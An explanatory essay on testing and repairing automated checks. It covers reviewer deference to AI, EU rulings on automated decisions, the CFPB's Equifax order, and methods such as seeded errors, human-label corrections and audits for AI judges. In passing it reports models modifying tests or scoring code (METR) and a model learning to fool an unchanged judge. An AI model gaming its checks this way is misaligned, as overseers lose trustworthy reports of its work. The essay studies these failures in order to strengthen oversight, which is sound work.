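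Reviewers can become less careful and less accurate when their software improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of varying quality and found that those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI.

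One way to reduce blind agreement with an AI is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar designs worked, though people disliked the most effective ones. A company that measures its reviewers by speed has little reason to adopt these designs.

### EU law and the symbolic reviewer

The Uber drivers relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Metikoš (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, describes it as a prohibition. The article has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorizes or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, people generally have the right to have a human intervene, to give their point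 of view and to contest the result.

Because the rule covers decisions made "solely" by automated means, companies can try to avoid it by adding a person at the end. EU data protection authorities tried to prevent this by issuing guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam case involved a reviewer inside the company. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company's software produced a score and another company made the decision.

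The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. She asked the bureau to explain the score and delete information she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that the bank, not the bureau, had made the decision.

The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also worried that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

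The ruling did not ban credit scores. SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions, although the judges doubted that the German law it cited was valid. The judges didn't define "strongly". If a bank rejects 97 of 100 people with low scores, that rate alone doesn't show whether the bank followed the score blindly or examined each application and agreed with the score.

A second ruling, in February 2025, made such decisions easier to challenge. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

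US law has no general equivalent of the SCHUFA test. If that test applied to nH Predict, UnitedHealth could not win merely by showing that a doctor had signed every denial, because the court would also ask how strongly the denials depended on the algorithm's forecast.

For content moderation, the DSA requires qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and it bars the platform from making those decisions by automated means alone. It doesn't specify how many staff are needed. Drecksler (2026) reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, about 41 percent fewer than in October 2024, while software made 94.1 percent of its removals without human review. Some of the lost jobs may not have involved complaints.

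### Language models that read the whole complaint

The systems above rejected people without needing a language model. A language model could improve on them by reading what a person wrote. Van Terheyden's appeal contained a test result, a doctor's reasoning and an objection to Cigna's logic, and no diagnosis code could have conveyed all three.

The American Arbitration Association, which handles private disputes, has built a system around this ability. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are argued only on paper. The system summarizes each side's claims, lets the parties check the summaries for mistakes, and drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review. Letting the parties correct the summaries is a useful safeguard that credit disputes lack. But the human arbitrator starts with a finished draft, and the radiologists deferred most under that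 arrangement.

A model that interprets a complaint correctly may still reject it. A company writes the model's instructions and chooses which records it can see. If those instructions present the company's policy as correct, a model could interpret van Terheyden's objection correctly and still send him a polite, detailed letter explaining why the missing earlier diagnosis ruled out payment. Such a letter might persuade more people to give up than a form letter does, which would lower the number of appeals and make the system look better.

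The evidence so far comes mostly from customer service, where fewer people dispute the facts. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company, some of whom received suggested replies from a language model. Agents who received suggestions resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced, and customers asked for a manager less often. The agents still answered customers themselves and could ignore the suggestions.

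In 2024 the Swedish payment company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and had cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to two. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. These are Klarna's own statements about itself, and a chat can also end quickly because the customer has given up.

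Language models can also help people who file complaints. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied complaints to the CFPB and found that those probably written with a language model were more likely to win relief. Their experiments suggested that clearer writing was part of the reason. People who struggle to write a formal letter may gain the most.

Automation has served customers best where they don't have to complain at all. Since 2019, the large British broadband and phone companies that joined a scheme run by the regulator, Ofcom, have paid customers automatically when a repair takes too long or an engineer misses an appointment. Even customers who would never have complained get the money. The company's own records contain the relevant facts, and the rule requires little judgment. A dispute over a debt rarely meets these conditions, but a dispute over a bankruptcy that a federal court has already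 dismissed does.

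## How can an automated check be tested and repaired?

The CFPB's 2025 settlement with Equifax required the company to pay a penalty and rebuild much of its dispute system. Many of the required repairs have an equivalent for AI judges. But the order does not require anyone to measure how often Equifax confirms a false entry, except in disputes about bankruptcies. Measuring that requires other methods, such as planting errors or having people check a small sample by hand.

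### What Equifax has to change

Under the CFPB's order, Equifax may no longer adopt a furnisher's answer without evaluating it. It must also consider the consumer's documents and pass them on. Several more specific requirements support these rules:

- Equifax must write rules that catch illogical answers and review the rules every year. When an answer breaks one, Equifax has to try to resolve the contradiction, if necessary by asking the furnisher for more information.
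- It must keep a single record of each dispute for three years, containing what the consumer sent, what the furnisher answered, what changed in the file and how the dispute ended.
- Before it refuses a repeat dispute as frivolous, it must look at the record of any dispute about the same item in the previous 90 days.
- Its matching rules must look for deleted debts that come back under a different furnisher's name.
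- Its results letters must explain which dispute codes it sent to the furnisher.

These changes could help the consumer whose receipt nobody read in March or April. When she disputed the debt again in May, an employee would have to open the earlier record, which would contain the receipt. If Equifax had turned her complaint about a settlement into a vague code, she could see that in her letter.

The order also requires Equifax to review significant software changes before they go live and monitor their effects afterwards. In March 2022, Equifax put test code into a live system that calculated credit scores. The mistake lasted about three weeks and lowered more than 600,000 people's scores by at least 10 points. Another coding error that month duplicated disputed collection debts in 46,400 files.

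For bankruptcies, Equifax must check disputed information against a public record source or the court's records, and assess a sample of these disputes every month. This is the only part of the order that requires Equifax to compare its answers with an independent source. Equifax must also review samples of other disputes every quarter, but only to see whether it followed the order. That review could miss an error if an employee followed every step but still confirmed a debt that the consumer had paid.

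### Scoring the furnishers

Equifax used to ignore furnishers' track records. It must now create "furnisher metrics" to identify companies that may not be investigating disputes properly and to decide whose data should be removed from credit files. The metrics must include how often a furnisher gives illogical answers, how often consumers dispute the same item again, and how often the furnisher verifies its own data.

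Each of these numbers is ambiguous by itself, but the combination is more useful, as these invented furnishers show:

| Furnisher | Disputes verified | Repeat disputes | Illogical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with accurate data and careful staff | 90% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Debt collector whose staff confirm almost everything | 90% | 12% | 2% |
| Lender whose software confirms almost everything | 90% | 3% | 0.1% |

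The metrics would identify the debt collector but would not distinguish the careful bank from the lender, whose software never gives contradictory answers and whose customers tend to give up after one attempt. To tell those two apart, Equifax would have to ask both for the documents behind a random sample of their answers.

Furnishers could also learn to manipulate their scores. A company can lower its verification rate by changing an unimportant field whenever it receives a dispute, or by deleting accurate debts that aren't worth defending. The order requires Equifax to review the metrics every year, which gives it a chance to notice the manipulation.

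An AI developer could similarly record, for each model and type of task, how often the judge approves the model's work, how often the judge's verdicts contradict one another, and how often someone later reopens an approved item. Developers have published some figures of this kind, such as Anthropic's figure for false alarms in code review.

### Does the order still stand?

The order apparently remained in force in the summer of 2026. In late June, the CFPB's case page, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, showed no termination. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), compiled later by the advocacy groups Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, lists at least 23 settlements that the agency had ended or weakened. Equifax's order is not on the list.

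A 2023 order about TransUnion's handling of security freezes ended three years early, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*. The CFPB (2025) also waived any alleged failure to comply with the order. The agency could do the same for Equifax, whose order would otherwise run until about January 2031.

No results under the order are publicly known. Equifax must send the CFPB a yearly compliance report, sworn under penalty of perjury, but the order doesn't require either of them to publish it. Equifax's steady rate of relief in 2025 can't substitute for those results, because it measures how often complaints were answered favorably, whether or not the answers were correct.

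A regulator also needs staff to enforce an order. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations, opened one enforcement case under its new priorities and lost almost 40 percent of its staff. The CFPB told GAO that the changes were meant to reduce the burden of regulation and respect the legal limits on its authority. It has also deleted supervisory reports from its website (Berry, 2026, *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*).

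The order also depends on the CFPB responding to Equifax. Equifax had to submit its rules for handling illogical answers and debts that reappear by April 2025, two months after the agency's new leadership took over. Equifax must put the rules into effect once the CFPB says it has no objection. If the CFPB never replies, Equifax could argue that it is still waiting. The public docket contains only the order and Equifax's agreement to it, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency has replied.

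### The same repairs for an AI judge

If an AI judge relies on a model's description of its own work, it adopts the model's answer without evaluating it. For example, a coding model might report that all tests pass, and the judge might accept this without running them. Developers often avoid this problem by running the tests automatically. But METR reported in 2025 that some leading models had modified tests or scoring code to get better results, so the tests have to be kept where the model can't change them.

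Researchers have also tried rules that catch illogical verdicts. A judge that picks answer A when it comes first should still pick it when it comes second. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues swapped the order in 2023, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in only about 65 percent of cases. They suggested counting a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times. Newer judges may do better, but as in credit disputes, consistent verdicts can still be wrong, because a judge that mistakes a false statement for a true one can approve it in either order.

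A single record for each check would include the task, the model's answer, the evidence given to the judge, its verdict and the judge's version. Software for testing AI models often keeps logs like this, and Anthropic could search for past security incidents because it had kept records. The most useful addition is what people learned later. If a bug appears six months after the judge approved the code, a developer should be able to find the verdict and see whether the judge missed the bug or never received the relevant file.

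A consumer with a good case may have to dispute a credit report several times, but with an AI judge, repeated attempts may let a bad answer through. Suppose a judge approves 10 percent of wrong answers, and a model submits ten different wrong answers to the same problem. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one answer passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. The judge can't distinguish the tenth answer from a first attempt unless it has access to the earlier rejections.

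Afrin and Shihab analyzed a similar problem, in which a model generates *K* answers and keeps the one that a panel of judges scores highest. The part of their upper limit that depends on the number of answers grows with the square root of log *K*. This growth is slow but never stops, and going from 10 answers to 100 raises that part by about 40 percent. Limiting the number of attempts is an obvious precaution, but no known published test measures how much a record of earlier rejections would help.

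Software developers routinely rerun old tests after a change, and they can do the same with a judge, because a new version may have new weaknesses. They should also repeat the tests when the model the judge checks has changed, because a model can learn to fool an unchanged judge, as the solver did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a mistake planted to see whether a check catches it. Because the tester knows the right answer, the share of planted errors that the check misses directly measures its false verification rate for errors of that kind.

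If a check misses a share *f* of these errors, its chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of 1 percent, the chance of catching 300 out of 300 is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. A perfect result would therefore be surprising if the true rate were 1 percent or more, and the tester can put the rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Smaller tests and imperfect results allow weaker conclusions:

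| Errors planted | Errors missed | False verification rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

These limits do not depend on how many items the check handles. Equifax, with 765,000 disputes a month, would learn as much from 300 planted errors as a company with 10,000 would. The test also has to include correct items, because a check that rejected everything would catch all 300 errors.

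Planted errors show only whether a dispute system catches errors of the kind planted. A bureau could plant an error by changing a balance in its own files while the lender's records stayed correct. The lender would compare the two numbers and fix the mistake. But if the lender's records contained the same wrong balance, as they do when it fails to post a payment, the comparison would find nothing. A dispute system could therefore catch every error planted only in the bureau's files and still miss every error that is also in the lender's records.

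Suppose 60 percent of real errors resemble the planted ones, and the check misses 1 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest. Its overall false verification rate is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 80, or about 33 percent, which is much higher than the test on planted errors suggested.

To plant the harder kind, a bureau would need a lender's cooperation and volunteers willing to have a false entry in a test copy of their file. The volunteers would then dispute the entry with a genuine receipt. The employees and software handling the disputes would have to treat them as ordinary cases, and the bureau would have to keep real lenders from seeing the false entry. This is more work than altering a number in a database, but far less than investigating every dispute.

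Software engineers have studied how well planted errors represent real ones. They check a program's tests by making small deliberate changes to its code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. In 2014, René Just and colleagues compared these planted errors with 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73 percent of the real faults, tests that caught the fault also caught more of the planted errors than tests that missed it. Planted errors were therefore a useful guide to most real faults, but they represented the rest poorly.

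AI researchers have tried planting errors too. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to insert subtle bugs into AI-written code, and used the results to train a model to criticize code. When the model was tested on naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time, which is evidence that it learned more than how to find planted bugs. The model also reported some bugs that didn't exist.

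When a model generates the planted errors, correlated errors become a problem again. The model can deliberately plant only mistakes it can identify, and a similar judge will probably catch those. The test would never include the misconceptions that both models share. Errors taken from past failures, or written by specialists who know what the judge tends to miss, make the test harder and more realistic.

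### Correcting a judge with human labels

A developer can also start with real items and have people check a random sample. Human checks are expensive, so the developer tries to combine a few of them with many cheap verdicts from an AI judge.

In an invented example, a judge approves 85 percent of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts then check a random 500:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
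|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find the answer right | 380 | 10 | 390 |
| Experts find the answer wrong | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| **Total** | **430** | **70** | **500** |

In the sample, the judge approved 86 percent of answers and the experts 78 percent, so the judge's rate was 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 from 85 gives a corrected estimate of 77 percent for all 10,000 answers. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general version of this method, called prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 3.0 points, compared with 3.6 if the developer had used only the 500 expert checks. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 715 expert checks.

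In the same sample, the judge approved 50 of the 110 wrong answers, a false verification rate of 45 percent that the totals don't show. A developer could safely use this judge to estimate the model's overall accuracy, but not to decide which individual answers to publish.

Another correction uses the formula for the verified share from the discussion of credit disputes, solved for the share of items that are wrong:

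*p* = (*t* − *V*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *V* is the share of answers the judge approves (85 percent), *t* is the share of right answers it approves (97.4 percent) and *f* is its false verification rate (45.5 percent). The formula gives about 24 percent wrong and 76 percent right, close to the first estimate. Chungpa Lee and colleagues proposed reporting AI judges' results this way in 2025, with a margin of error that also reflects the uncertainty in *t* and *f*. The formula fails for a judge that approves every answer, because *t* − *f* is then zero and the model's accuracy can't be recovered from the judge's verdicts.

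Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this type of correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. In their experiments, the reduction was usually smaller.

An example suggests why. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong, and its judge also makes 100 mistakes. In a very favorable case, the judge catches every wrong answer, and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, of which only half are wrong. The developer doesn't know that the unflagged answers are all correct, so people still have to sample them. In this case, the calculated saving is almost exactly half.

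This result matters most for the best models, because a developer may have no judge more accurate than the model. The limit may not apply to a judge with an answer key or reliable tests, which can be much more accurate than the model. Otherwise, the developer has to keep paying people for labels, which go out of date when the model or the judge changes.

Human labels also contain mistakes. If an expert marks a good answer one point too low, every judge that scored it correctly appears one point too generous. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in the reference scores looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If the judges' shared error has a variance of 1 and the expert's noise has a variance of 0.5, the measured variance of the shared error is 1.5.

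Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent references. The developer measures the judges' errors against each reference and keeps only the part that appears in both measurements, which brings the figure in the example back to 1. This works only if the two references make unrelated mistakes, so they recommend combining different methods, such as an exact test and a separate judge, instead of two closely related language models.

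### Appeals to a person

Planted errors and samples help estimate how often a check fails, but they do little for a person harmed by one of those failures. That person's most direct remedy is an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision.

Reviewing appeals need not be very expensive. If consumers appealed 5 percent of Equifax's 765,000 monthly disputes and each appeal took half an hour, the company would need about 120 full-time reviewers. Equifax had 1,040 people handling disputes and complaints in 2021. The cost could rise quickly if many AI-written appeals arrived, or if reviewers had to telephone landlords and search old files.

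An appeal is only a formality when the reviewer has just the information the software used, has no time to disagree, or cannot change the result. Cigna's doctors and Uber's reviewers were accused of merely approving the software's decisions. Reviewers need the original documents, not just an AI summary, and their managers should not judge them mainly by speed.

A company can test its reviewers with planted errors too. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. A complaints department could give reviewers some cases in which it knows the automated decision is wrong. The share of these errors they catch would be more informative than the share of all decisions they reverse, which also depends on how good the decisions were.

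Appeals also leave out people who give up. The Equifax order requires the company to study a sample of repeat disputes every month, which should reveal some recurring faults, but that sample includes only people who tried again. A company would learn about those who gave up if it also had reviewers examine a random sample of unappealed decisions.

### Outside auditors

The order requires Equifax to hire an outside consultant, but only to test whether consumers understand its website and letters. Equifax audits its own handling of disputes. Internal auditors know the systems well and cost less, but they work for the company whose mistakes they count.

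The White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported on December 3, 2026. The agreement is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

The auditor's independence can make a large difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants reduced their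 pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Assessing an AI judge is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. An auditor would need to choose her own sample, see the evidence behind each verdict and plant errors without warning the developer. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an audit depends on access. Granting such access carries real risks for a developer, which must protect trade secrets and users' private data.

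An audit requirement can also have little effect if companies decide whether it applies to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may have been complying with the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide that their tools fall outside it. The effect of auditing the six AI companies may similarly depend on which systems the auditors examine and who chooses those systems.

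### Penalties for wrong approvals

Equifax (2026) reported revenue of $6.075 billion for 2025, so its $15 million penalty was less than a day's revenue. The order covers faults going back to October 2017. If the company had received 765,000 disputes a month throughout that period, the penalty would come to about 23 cents per dispute.

Private lawsuits may be a stronger incentive. In late 2025, Equifax set aside $30 million, twice the CFPB's penalty, to settle a group of class actions about consumers' credit files. Equifax also warns investors in its annual report that the number and cost of consumer lawsuits under the FCRA have increased substantially over several years.

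The effect of a penalty depends on how often someone discovers a false verification. If one in 1,000 false verifications leads to a $1,000 payment, each costs the company $1 on average, which is too little to justify spending $25 to check a signature. If an auditor examined one in 100 verified entries and the company paid $5,000 for each false one, the average cost would rise to $50. Checking a signature would then save the company money on average when the check was likely to prevent a false verification. Without the audits, even a large penalty could mainly encourage companies to settle quietly with the few people who sue.

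A developer can build a similar penalty into an AI judge's training or scoring. Suppose a judge earns one point for each correct approval, loses nine for each wrong one and gets nothing for passing an item to a person. It should then approve only when its confidence is at least 90 percent. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed the same arithmetic in 2025 for tests in which a model can answer a question or respond "I don't know." Someone must establish which approvals were wrong, so the penalty requires the same human labels or planted errors as the other methods.

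A penalty that is too high can make a check useless in the opposite way. A judge that loses points only for wrong approvals can avoid every penalty by approving nothing, leaving the people it was supposed to relieve to review everything themselves. Similarly, a credit bureau penalized only for keeping false entries could delete every disputed debt without investigating. That would help consumers with false entries, but also anyone who disputed a debt they owed, and lenders would soon stop trusting the reports.
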